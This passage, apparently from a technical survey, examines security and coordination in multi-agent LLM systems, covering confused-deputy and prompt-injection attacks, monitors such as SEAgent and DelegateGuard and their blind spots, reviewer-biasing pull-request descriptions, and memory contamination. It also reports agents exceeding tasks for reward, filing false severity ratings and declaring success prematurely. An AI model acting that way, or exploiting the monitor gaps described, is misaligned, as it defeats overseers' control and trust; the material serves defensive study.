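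Dantuluri and Sundi also found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, leave this narrowing to the developer. They ran a test on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, do better by tying each access token to one server. This stops an agent from reusing the token elsewhere, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

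The Cline project, which makes a coding tool with millions of users, had an agent whose only job was to sort incoming issue reports. Kanchi describes how this agent shared broad credentials with the project's release pipeline. The agent's compromise led to the publication of an unauthorised package, which affected the tool. If the agent's credentials had only let it read and perhaps label reports, which is all that sorting requires, whoever controlled it would have had no direct way to publish anything.

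### The confused deputy

Separate credentials do not by themselves prevent a confused deputy attack, in which a less privileged party gets a more privileged agent to use its credential on that party's behalf.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a third-party web-search agent, unaware that it has hidden instructions to request something else before each search. When the user searches, the agent broadcasts a request to unlock the front door, and the smart-lock agent unlocks it, even though the search agent has no access to the lock.

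A monitor that checks only the immediate caller would allow this, because the smart-lock agent is using its own tool. The intersection rule would block it, because the search agent has no permission to unlock doors and so can't pass that permission on. To apply the rule, the monitor must identify the search agent as the source of the request. It can't rely on the smart-lock agent for this, because that agent has already wrongly accepted the request as legitimate. The monitor can either track how information reached the smart-lock agent or require a grant to accompany each piece of work.

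### Tracking information flow with SEAgent

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system applies central rules that individual agents can't waive. It tracks information by building a graph during each round of work. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow records each message, tool call and result. In the smart-lock example, the arrows run from the search agent to the smart-lock agent and then to the unlocking tool.

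Developers label the nodes in advance. A tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. Agents and databases also have a trust label. Each policy rule specifies a path through the graph, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user.

The confused-deputy rule blocks the use of any tool above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears anywhere earlier on the path. It stops the search agent's request even if several trusted agents relay it. Similar rules cover untrusted database content and outside text that leads to a sensitive action, and another stops the system from emailing highly sensitive personal data.

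If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action. This departs from the principle of denying access by default, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let through an action that should be blocked, without anyone noticing. A user who answers "always allow" also creates a permanent exception that overrides the general rules.

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool under a separate model. The attack figures below come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The other figures come from a modified version of API-Bank, which tests ordinary tool use.

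| Measure | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0.00% |
| Correct calls, one-tool tasks | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct calls, two-tool tasks | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct calls, three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |

The two defences differed more clearly against attacks through poisoned databases. In the worst category, these attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT 54.55% of the time and never against SEAgent.

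The zeros depend on rules written for these kinds of attack and on good labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for confused deputies and relied on a case study. SEAgent also blocked two legitimate tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. As Ji and colleagues suggest, labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these errors, but it would also let through hostile text added to an article.

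The effect on task success is harder to judge. The API-Bank figures above exclude SEAgent's memory component, which carries selected information from one round to the next and keeps different users' histories apart. With that component on, SEAgent averaged 68.29%, against 72.97% for the unprotected agent, and scored 50.00% against 74.39% on two-tool tasks. In a separate multi-agent test, SEAgent met more of the users' goals than an unprotected team, but the test omitted the labels and policy rules because the tools were simulated. We therefore don't know how its access control affects a multi-agent team's task success.

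SEAgent also assumes that agents exceed their tasks only when hostile input prompts them to, but Kanchi's agents did so for a reward. If the release agent cancels the coder's test to finish sooner, both agents are trusted, no outside text is involved and none of the four published rules applies. SEAgent would allow the cancellation unless the company added a rule about who owns each job.

### Capabilities bound to a purpose

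DelegateGuard, the system built by Tran-Truong and colleagues, attaches authority to each piece of work instead. It uses capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify what their holders may do. Each capability refers to a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the holder, p the purpose, L the kinds of data the holder may move, O the permitted operations and S the permitted destinations. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant. An action must satisfy every part of the grant, and every grant above it in the chain must still be active.

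Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator assigns the formatting to a second agent. That agent's grant lets it transform the text and send it to the user. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in the contract to send the text to an outside address, the monitor blocks the transfer because the address isn't a permitted destination.

SEAgent allows any flow that its rules don't forbid, so one set of rules can cover many tasks. DelegateGuard needs a suitable grant for each task because it refuses any action the grant doesn't allow. However, a grant can express limits that a list of approved tools can't. DelegateGuard refused all ten violations that Tran-Truong and colleagues tried, all of which a list of approved tools permitted. In each violation, an agent either acted after its task was cancelled or sent the wrong kind of data to an approved destination.

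The purpose adds limited protection because the monitor can't verify that an action serves it. The monitor checks only that a text label, such as "contract.summarize/format", falls within the granted purpose. When the researchers manipulated the labels, the limits on data and destinations stopped the attacks, not the purpose check.

In longer conversations between agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 to 9 in 45 attacked workflows, and all 45 legitimate tasks still finished. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent put confidential details in public comments that it was allowed to post. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores the content and volume of messages can prevent this. Such a monitor can't block a comment that contains a secret without also blocking harmless ones. In a related test, a filter that searched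 outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

### Policies that must change with every task

A common objection is that assignments change faster than access policies. Kanchi argues that no organisation reissues its policies for every ticket, and that limiting permissions to single tasks is unachievable in real systems. Christodorescu and colleagues add that by the time a user changes the task, the agent's context may contain untrusted text, which could influence a model that works out the new policy. Clearing the context avoids this but discards the agent's work.

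Adjusting permissions quickly is easier than deciding what they should cover. A company can keep its existing roles and have the monitor look up the current assignment at each call, as Kanchi's own reference monitor did. Issuing a narrower token took about 5.4 microseconds in Dantuluri and Sundi's prototype. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in the initial grant by varying it while keeping their monitor fixed. With the correct grant, none of 45 attacks succeeded, but adding a single outside destination for convenience let 30 succeed. Omitting one necessary operation blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

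The billing company can handle its routine work this way. Its orchestrator is an ordinary program that already records which agent has which task, so it can issue standard grants from that record without reading any agent's context. A task that fits no template still needs either a person's decision or a broader grant, and the broader grant is tempting under deadline pressure. The objection is therefore right about unusual tasks, because nobody has a quick, reliable way to write a narrow policy for them.

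Official guidance doesn't yet settle how to limit an agent's permissions. In a February 2026 draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions aren't fully predictable, and how to handle delegated authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf. The candidate standards include OAuth, which issues limited access tokens, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs verifiable identities. The proposed project would cover agents inside an organisation, including those that develop and deploy software, and would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

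The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The institute's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since released a summary of them, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. For now, these documents give companies questions and possible standards but set no requirements.

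### Permitted actions that add up to a violation

A more fundamental objection is that the monitor checks only one action at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a series of permitted actions can still break a policy that applies to the whole task.

In one experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-30B handled a calendar whose owner had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Each action was allowed on its own, but in 22 of 60 runs the total disclosure exceeded the limit. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose only reduced the violations to 20. A guard that kept a running total eliminated them, and it blocked none of the 120 control runs that stayed within the limit. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

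The remedy is for the monitor to record what has already happened. The procedure at the start of this section could do this by storing a total in the grant and updating it after each call. But the monitor also has to count the right quantity, and a company may discover which one that is only after a violation.

### Checking effects

An action can also break a rule because of facts that appear in neither the action nor the agent's context. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files contains pay guidance that only personnel staff and managers may see, but nothing in its name or the agent's instructions indicates this. Across 60 risky cases of this kind, each of five models committed 54 to 59 violations.

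Wu and Gong's monitor, Sentinel, keeps a graph of the organisation's people, documents and projects, including facts hidden from the agent, such as who may read a file. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies it to a copy of the graph and tests the result against seven rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. In the onboarding example, the action would let information flow from the restricted file to the engineer, which breaks a rule.

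Sentinel's decisions were correct 93.0% of the time, against 68.8% for a filter that checked only content. Wu and Gong say the conditions were favourable. They wrote the benchmark and supplied the graph, and every category of violation had a matching rule. A real company's records would be less complete, and a wrong or missing fact would lead to a wrong decision.

A monitor like this could in principle catch the false severity ratings that got past Kanchi's defences, if it got the facts of each incident from a source other than the agent that benefits. Kanchi regards extending such monitors to competing agents as an open problem, partly because a monitor must also let agents compete legitimately for shared resources.

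### Violations that no single run contains

Checking effects still means judging one run at a time, and Pandey and colleagues prove that this misses a class of violations. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Two versions of the same week have identical free slots, but one busy block is an ordinary meeting in the first version and a confidential interview in the second. The assistant offers slot 10 in the first version and slot 11 in the second. Both slots are free, so each offer is allowed, but the choice depends on the secret. Someone who knows this pattern could learn about the interview from the offer.

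The rule that the assistant breaks applies to pairs of runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the ordinary input, such as the request, and hi is the private context. D selects the part of that context that may affect the answer, in this case whether each slot is free. α(obs) is what the assistant discloses, described in terms relevant to the policy. If two runs have the same request and the same free slots, their offers must match.

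Any run compared with itself satisfies the rule, so no single run can break it. A monitor that sees only one run and never raises a false alarm must accept every run, so it detects no violations. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works or how capable it is.

Pandey and colleagues illustrated this with nine language models acting as monitors. When the models saw one action at a time, eight never blocked the assistant in 30 trials. The ninth blocked it in three trials, but also blocked a harmless version once. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem every time and the other detected it in 17 of 30 trials.

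Much of what the earlier enforcement mechanisms do is still possible despite this result. Pandey and colleagues divide a task's policy into five parts, and a monitor with enough information about a single run can enforce most of it, including the limits on delegated authority. The theorem also doesn't predict how often agents break the remaining rule. The researchers found no leak of this kind in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the rate in that test is below about 3.7% with 95% confidence.

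An operator who needs to detect such leaks can accept false alarms or compare runs, either live or in a later audit. Because agents behave partly at random, these comparisons give only statistical evidence that an agent is safe, not proof. Preventing the leak is simpler where the task allows it. If the assistant writes its offer from a calendar that shows only free and busy slots, the reason for a busy block can't affect the offer. This takes an extra run and gives up any legitimate use of the hidden details, but no monitor has to recognise the leak.

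## Separate contexts and what agents pass to each other

The scheduling assistant can't reveal why a block is busy if it never reads the reason. Separate contexts limit whole agents in the same way. When an orchestrator starts a subagent with a fresh context, the subagent has only what the orchestrator sends it and what its own tools can find. This keeps out private details and irrelevant text, but it can also keep out facts the subagent needs.

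### What a subagent receives and returns

Suppose the billing company's planner starts a subagent to search the repository for the places where the software rounds prices. The harness builds a new context from the subagent's standing instructions, its tool descriptions and the planner's brief. The subagent opens sixty files and follows some false leads, but only its reply, a list of four places, enters the planner's context.

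The subagent has no access to earlier information that the planner left out of the brief. If an engineer told the planner an hour ago to leave the tax folder alone and the brief omits this, the subagent doesn't receive that instruction. Losing a restriction could be as harmful as losing a fact, since the agents Qu and colleagues tested overstepped more often without a written statement of what the user had authorised.

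Information also gets lost when the subagent reports back. The planner receives a list of four places, but the list doesn't show whether the subagent searched the whole repository or stopped early. Anthropic compares repeated summaries to a game of telephone. In its research system, subagents can save their full output to a file and return a reference to it, so another agent can open the original.

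In early versions of that system, the lead agent sometimes gave its subagents little more than the instruction "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent couldn't correct them partway through, because it waited for each group of subagents to finish.

### The dispute over sharing context

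In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice on consecutive days. Yan (2025), writing for Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents should share as much context as possible. In Yan's example, one subagent builds the background for a copy of the video game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The first misreads its task and produces scenery from a different game. Sending both subagents the original request might prevent that mistake, but the bird and the background could still clash in style because the request doesn't specify one.

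Yan argued that every action contains decisions that nobody wrote down, and that agents working in parallel can't see one another's. Yan recommended sharing the full record of an agent's work and, by default, using a single agent that works through the task in order. For very long tasks, a second model would compress the history. Yan admitted that this compression is hard to get right, so even a single agent can still lose information when its history is summarized.

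Anthropic reported the next day that separate contexts had helped on research tasks. A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among subagents and succeeded, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

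The multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Single agents used about 4 times as many as chats, so the multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many as single agents. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens. That gain applies to models from mid-2025.

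The two positions were closer than they looked. Anthropic's subagents gathered information and didn't edit a shared product, so their unstated decisions had fewer chances to conflict. Anthropic also wrote that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context, and that most coding has fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed the difference in spending. They start from a result in information theory called the data processing inequality:

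I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here Y is the correct answer, C is the full context, M is the set of messages that agents write from C, and I measures how much information one quantity provides about another. An agent with C could write the messages itself and then do whatever their recipient would have done, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M.

This argument holds only if the messages contain nothing that isn't in C and the single agent makes full use of C. The first condition fails if subagents read web pages that the single agent never opened. The second often fails when the context is long.

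Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, giving each side the same limit on reasoning tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct and the best team 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, they averaged 42.6% and 42.3%. When random words replaced 30% of the words in the context, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% a team whose agents worked in sequence was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put a team ahead. The tests used no tools, so they are weak evidence about research systems like Anthropic's.

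### When a fresh context is worth the loss

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) treats the dispute as a comparison of two drawbacks. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context grows. A chain of agents avoids this but loses some information at each handoff.

In the simplest version of their model, each agent performs one step and then hands over. Each step adds k tokens to a single agent's context, and a handoff note takes up s tokens. The model measures loss as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that losses from successive steps add up. Each extra token in context adds λ to the loss at a step, and each handoff adds h. At step t, the single agent carries k(t − 1) tokens of earlier work, while a fresh agent carries only the s tokens of the note. Over a task of L steps, the fresh contexts save λ(kL/2 − s) per handoff on average. Separation is worthwhile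 when this exceeds h, or

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

With the paper's illustrative values of k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5, so separate agents do better from step 22 onward. If longer contexts do no harm, λ is zero and separate agents never do better, which is the case Tran and Kiela's theorem describes.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Some transactions cancelled earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the agent had to know the original amount. In one arrangement, a single agent processed each ledger in one conversation. In the other, a new agent took over every five transactions and received a short note containing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right.

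| Transactions | One long context | Fresh contexts with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The separate agents outperformed the single agent at every ledger length. At 100 transactions, both arrangements generated about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent read 2 million tokens and the separate agents only 200,000, because the single agent reread its growing history at every step. Separate contexts therefore don't have to use as many tokens as research systems do.

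No transaction referred back more than twelve steps, so the researchers could specify exactly what a note needed to contain. That is often impossible in real handoffs. A coder, for example, can't list in advance every detail that a later edit will depend on. Longer notes appeared to lose less information, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish this. The model predicted that separation would start to perform better at 10 transactions, but the researchers didn't test ledgers that short.

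In a separate pilot, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text between an instruction and an arithmetic problem. The arithmetic error rate was 5.5% with no added text and 6.0% with about 63,000 tokens, but the share of responses that omitted a required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. The instruction concerned only the format, but if rules about scope lose their effect in the same way, an agent with a long history may stop following its limits while still doing its job well. A fresh context puts those limits close to the task again, provided the brief includes them.

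### A handoff from coder to reviewer

Suppose the coder has finished change 212, the fix for the invoice rounding error. Its context contains several hours of work, including its opinion that one failing test has nothing to do with the change. The harness starts the reviewer with a fresh context and sends it this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Number 212, at an exact version of the coder's branch |
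| Requirement | Round each invoice line to the nearest cent, with half cents rounded up. The total must equal the sum of the printed lines. |
| Changed lines | The full text of the edits to the rounding program and its tests |
| Test results | 418 passed. 1 failed: "a refund cancels the original charge". |
| Access | Read the repository at this version, run tests in a sandbox, and comment |
| Instructions | Run the complete test suite. Try inputs that should fail. Don't edit the code. |
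| Expected reply | Approve or reject. For each problem, give the line, an input that triggers it, the expected and actual results, and the severity. |

The harness copies the changed lines and test results directly to the reviewer, so the coder can't misreport them. It leaves out the coder's conversation and notes. The reviewer's tools must also be unable to open them, because an agent with a fresh context can still read files.

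The instruction to run every test is meant to stop checking agents from declaring success after one or two tests pass, which Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns they often do.

The reviewer rejects the change and reports two problems. First, the program rounds a charge of $2.345 up to $2.35 but a refund of −$2.345 up to −$2.34, leaving the customer owing a cent. Second, the program assumes that every currency has cents, which is wrong for yen. The coder fixes the first problem and answers the second by citing an engineer's earlier statement that the company bills only in dollars.

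The coder's longer context is useful here because the reviewer couldn't have known about the engineer's statement. But the same context could lead the coder to dismiss a real fault. The company can let the coder respond to findings but leave approval to the reviewer, so that the coder can't pass its own work.

### How much the reviewer should know

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents together, though it still let only one of them write. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that Devin Review, the company's reviewing agent, found an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed change to a repository) written by Devin. About 58% of the bugs were severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes. The review worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand.

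Yan gives two main reasons. A reviewer without the coder's instructions has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question an instruction that the coder simply followed, such as a user's request for an insecure design. The reviewer also has a much shorter context than a coder that has worked for hours, and models tend to miss details in long contexts. After the review, Devin filters the findings using what it knows about the user's wishes. Without this step, the agents could keep repeating the same arguments or start work that nobody requested.

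This is a company's account of its own product. Yan gives no bug counts for a reviewer that shared context and no false-alarm rate, so the two bugs per pull request don't measure the benefit of separation.

Song (2026) made that comparison on a small scale in *Cross-Context Review*. Song put five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

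| Review | What the reviewer could read | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | Full history | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, twice | Full history and first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with request | Original request and finished work | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | Finished work only | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same session. Its advantages over a single same-session review and over a fresh review with the original request could both be due to chance. Song's first version reported significant advantages over all three alternatives, but they shrank after Song averaged all the runs and excluded one whose records couldn't be verified. Even the best reviews missed more than 70% of the errors.

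The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the reviewer of change 212 should see the requirement. Anthropic's example gives the checking agent the requirements, while Yan credits part of Devin Review's success to leaving them out. A reviewer without the requirement can detect that refunds leave a cent behind, but it can't determine that the company wanted half cents rounded up. The company could run one review without the requirement and a second with it, but that would take another session.

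The case for withholding the coder's opinion is stronger. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) examines how the author's reputation, the wording of the task and the results of earlier checks can bias a model that looks for security flaws. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), these cues biased all eight models in that study, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code. The same paper describes an attack in which misleading pull-request descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. Results on false comments inside the code are mixed. One group used them to evade detection and found that removing them worked better than telling the model to distrust them, while another found no significant effect on leading models.

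### Google's comparison of agent arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team. The study, from Google and MIT, covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total reasoning budget. The percentages below show each team's average success relative to the single agent's.

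| Team | Who communicates | Financial analysis | Minecraft planning | Software repair | Error amplification in run records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody, until a program joins the answers | +57% | −70.0% | −14.9% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | +74.5% | −41.5% | −5.4% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | Each agent with an orchestrator | +80.8% | −50.3% | −3.1% | 4.4 |
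| Hybrid | Orchestrator plus some direct messages | +73.1% | −39.1% | −2.1% | 5.1 |

The financial tasks divided well, since one agent could read news, another could read company filings, and a third could assess operations. The Minecraft tasks were poorly suited to division. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

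Kim and colleagues also found that teams gained less as the single agent's success rate rose, and usually did worse than the single agent when that rate was above about 45%. This may explain part of the contrast between the financial tasks, where the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, and the planning tasks, where it succeeded 56.8% of the time. But teams can also do worse when the single agent's success rate is low. On a set of command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34.4% of the time, and centralized teams did 19.2% worse.

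*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The full study defines it as the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the run records. A value of 17.2 therefore doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Overall, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, centralized teams 53.7%, and independent teams 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate.

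The central coordinator helped by checking the work. The independent teams' answers were combined without being compared, so no agent could catch another's mistake. Agents in those teams overlooked already established facts at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams. A coordinator that only forwards messages would probably help less, and it can also pass one agent's bad output to all the others.

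The study's statistical model is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting success. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance across six sets of tasks, compared with 51% across four sets in the earlier version. The software repair and command-line results are based on only 20 tasks per combination.

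The follow-up *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (October 2026) disputes the idea that larger teams must bring diminishing returns. It tests agents that have no assigned jobs and publish their findings to a common datastore. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, performance kept improving up to 128 agents. The paper attributes the poor scaling of other arrangements to agents having to read an unlimited amount of one another's output. If that is right, the size of each agent's context may limit a team more than the number of agents does.

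### Which tasks suit separate contexts

Separation works best when the parts of a task need little from one another and each result is short compared with the material it came from. Examples include searches on different topics, two software components with an agreed interface, and a review that needs only the finished work. Anchan and Sen cite a test in which a system had to calculate the results of several investors' trades from long price tables. When experts assigned each investor's calculations to separate agents, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, so where the work was divided mattered more than having several agents.

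Separation works badly when each step depends on details of the last one, or when agents make parallel choices that have to match. Anthropic objects to dividing work by job for this reason. In one of its experiments, agents assigned as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. By this standard, the billing company has a good case for separating the reviewer from the coder, but a weaker one for separating the planner. It may still want a separate planner for security, so that the agent reading public bug reports can't edit code.

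The right amount of context also depends on the second agent's job. Cognition gives its reviewer none of the coder's context, but Yan recommends sending a full copy to a stronger model when the coding model calls it for advice. An adviser has to continue the coder's line of work, so it needs a record of what the coder has tried. For a reviewer, which has to test that work, the coder's reasons could lead it to accept a mistake.

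Agents don't reliably keep track of these differences. Yan reports that Cognition's managing agents assumed they shared state with the agents they started, when they didn't. The billing company's planner might tell the coder to "use the rounding rule from the plan" when the plan exists only in the planner's context, and the coder may then invent a rule. Yan describes a similar problem with advisers. When the main agent hadn't opened a file, they often made up theories about it instead of telling the agent to read the file and ask again. A brief should contain the rule itself or the exact location of a file that the coder can open, and should tell the coder to report anything missing before it starts work.

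## Shared memory and message histories

An orchestrator that writes a brief chooses both the text and the agent that will read it. With shared memory, an agent stores text that other agents read later, and often nobody decides who should use it or for which task. The text can outlast the conversation that gave it context, and later agents may treat it as fact.

### How a note becomes a premise

The billing company's agents might share a memory of past work. A sales manager asks the coder how many active customers the company has and adds that, for this report, "active" means having paid in the last 90 days. The coder saves the question, the definition and the database query it wrote. A week later, the harness condenses the entry to save space, keeping the definition but dropping the manager's name and the words "for this report". Then the finance team asks for the number of active customers,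 meaning those with an open contract. The stored definition resembles the request, so the harness adds it to the agent's context. The agent counts customers who paid in the last 90 days, and finance has no reason to doubt the number.

Every read and write in this example lies within the agents' permissions, so a monitor that checks only permissions would refuse nothing.

Shared memory takes several forms. In a group chat, every agent reads every earlier message, so a remark meant for one agent reaches all of them. A scratchpad is a file where agents keep notes on the current task. Long-term memory lasts from one session to the next and soon outgrows a model's context, so the harness retrieves only a few entries, often those closest in meaning to the request. Some operators pool long-term memory across users, so what an agent learns while working for one person can be reused for another.

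An audit of final answers alone can't detect private data that spreads through messages between agents or their shared memory. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks, therefore examines these channels as well as the final answer. A prototype filter cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell by 4.7 percentage points.

### Accidental contamination between users

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured how often one user's harmless request spoils another's. They describe any shared memory with three operations. After the agent serves user u, the system writes to the store S:

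S⁺ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

Here x is the request, y is the answer and a is the agent's actions. When user v later sends a request x′, the system reads part of the store, z = R(S⁺, v, x′), and the agent f produces its answer and actions from v, x′ and z. User u can therefore affect user v only through z. To measure this effect, the researchers ran each later task twice, once with S and once with S⁺.

The tests covered two systems, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, in this case from the MIMIC-III and eICU databases. It stores each question with background knowledge and the code that answered it, then retrieves similar entries as examples. MURMUR simulates a team's Slack workspace in which the agent reads the full message history of all users.

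The researchers wrote 34 conventions that suited one user but would cause an error for another. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent could complete without it, and ran each pair three times. The table shows the share of runs in which the convention changed the later result, first with the raw memory and then after a cleaning step.

| Type of contamination | Example | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
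|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic: the meaning of a term | "Last year" means the past 12 months | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation: the treatment of data | Round costs to whole numbers | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural: the way of working | Count each patient only once | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All types | | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

In one Slack case, a user agreed with the agent that the "general" channel was for official announcements. A later user asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was "general". The agent posted it in "random" instead, halving the survey's reach.

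These rates measure how often contamination occurred with GPT-4o once a conflicting convention was in memory and a related request arrived, and newer models may do better. They don't show how often contamination occurs in an ordinary office, because the researchers designed each convention to cause an error and chose later tasks related to it.

The cleaning step used a language model to rewrite each interaction before storage. The model kept the facts and the solution but removed personal preferences, local definitions and special procedures. If it couldn't separate the two groups, it stored nothing. This worked well on Slack, where the memory contained only conversation. In EHRAgent, the cleaner removed the sentence that asked for rounding, but the stored code still rounded the numbers, and the agent copied the code. Yang and colleagues think a program could find and remove a single rounding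 command. A procedural convention is harder to remove because it can shape the whole query.

The agent probably copied more from memory on MIMIC-III, where more than half of the queries combine several tables and are harder to write from scratch. This may be why cleaning removed most of the rounding errors on eICU but fewer on MIMIC-III.

Most of the resulting failures were silent. On eICU with raw memory, 98% of failures were confident wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. On MIMIC-III, 59% were confident wrong answers and 41% were missing answers, because altered queries crashed more often.

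Some false entries may correct themselves. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which tested 20 models, found that injected facts corrected themselves when they conflicted with the model's training. An entry that records a local convention, such as the sales manager's definition of an active customer, may not be corrected this way, because nothing in the model's training contradicts it.

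### Summaries that hide their origin

A company could scan its agents' memory for harmful entries, but a summary may keep the influence of a harmful message without the words the scanner looks for. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, call this memory laundering. They simulated online discussions in which the first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive and the other agents had neutral instructions. Each agent read the message it was answering and a running summary of the discussion.

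The researchers ran 200 pairs of discussions with GPT-4o mini, changing only the first agent's instructions within each pair. They used a classifier to score every text for toxicity from 0 to 1 and treated scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. Every summary scored below 0.5, so a monitor with that threshold would have passed them all, although the average score was 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one.

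The researchers then compared the messages that followed these passing summaries:

SPG = E[toxicity of next message | summary passes, hostile start] − E[toxicity of next message | summary passes, neutral start]

SPG is the sub-threshold propagation gap, and E is an average. The gap was 0.141 − 0.001 = 0.140, so later agents became more hostile even though their memory looked clean.

Part of that gap may come from the previous message, which the agents also read. When they read only the summary, the gap was 0.097, but the average rise across all later messages was much smaller, at 0.012, so the size of the summary's own effect is uncertain. The gap also varied by model. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it was only 0.015 even when the agents read both texts.

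Cleaning worked better before summarization than after it. Rewriting the finished summaries left a gap of 0.086. Redacting toxic messages before the system stored and summarized them reduced the gap to 0.0004, and rewriting them at that stage reduced it to 0.0006. Early cleaning has an extra advantage in this comparison because it also removes hostile text from the messages that agents read directly. Even so, a threshold filter has little to act on once a summary has removed the insults.

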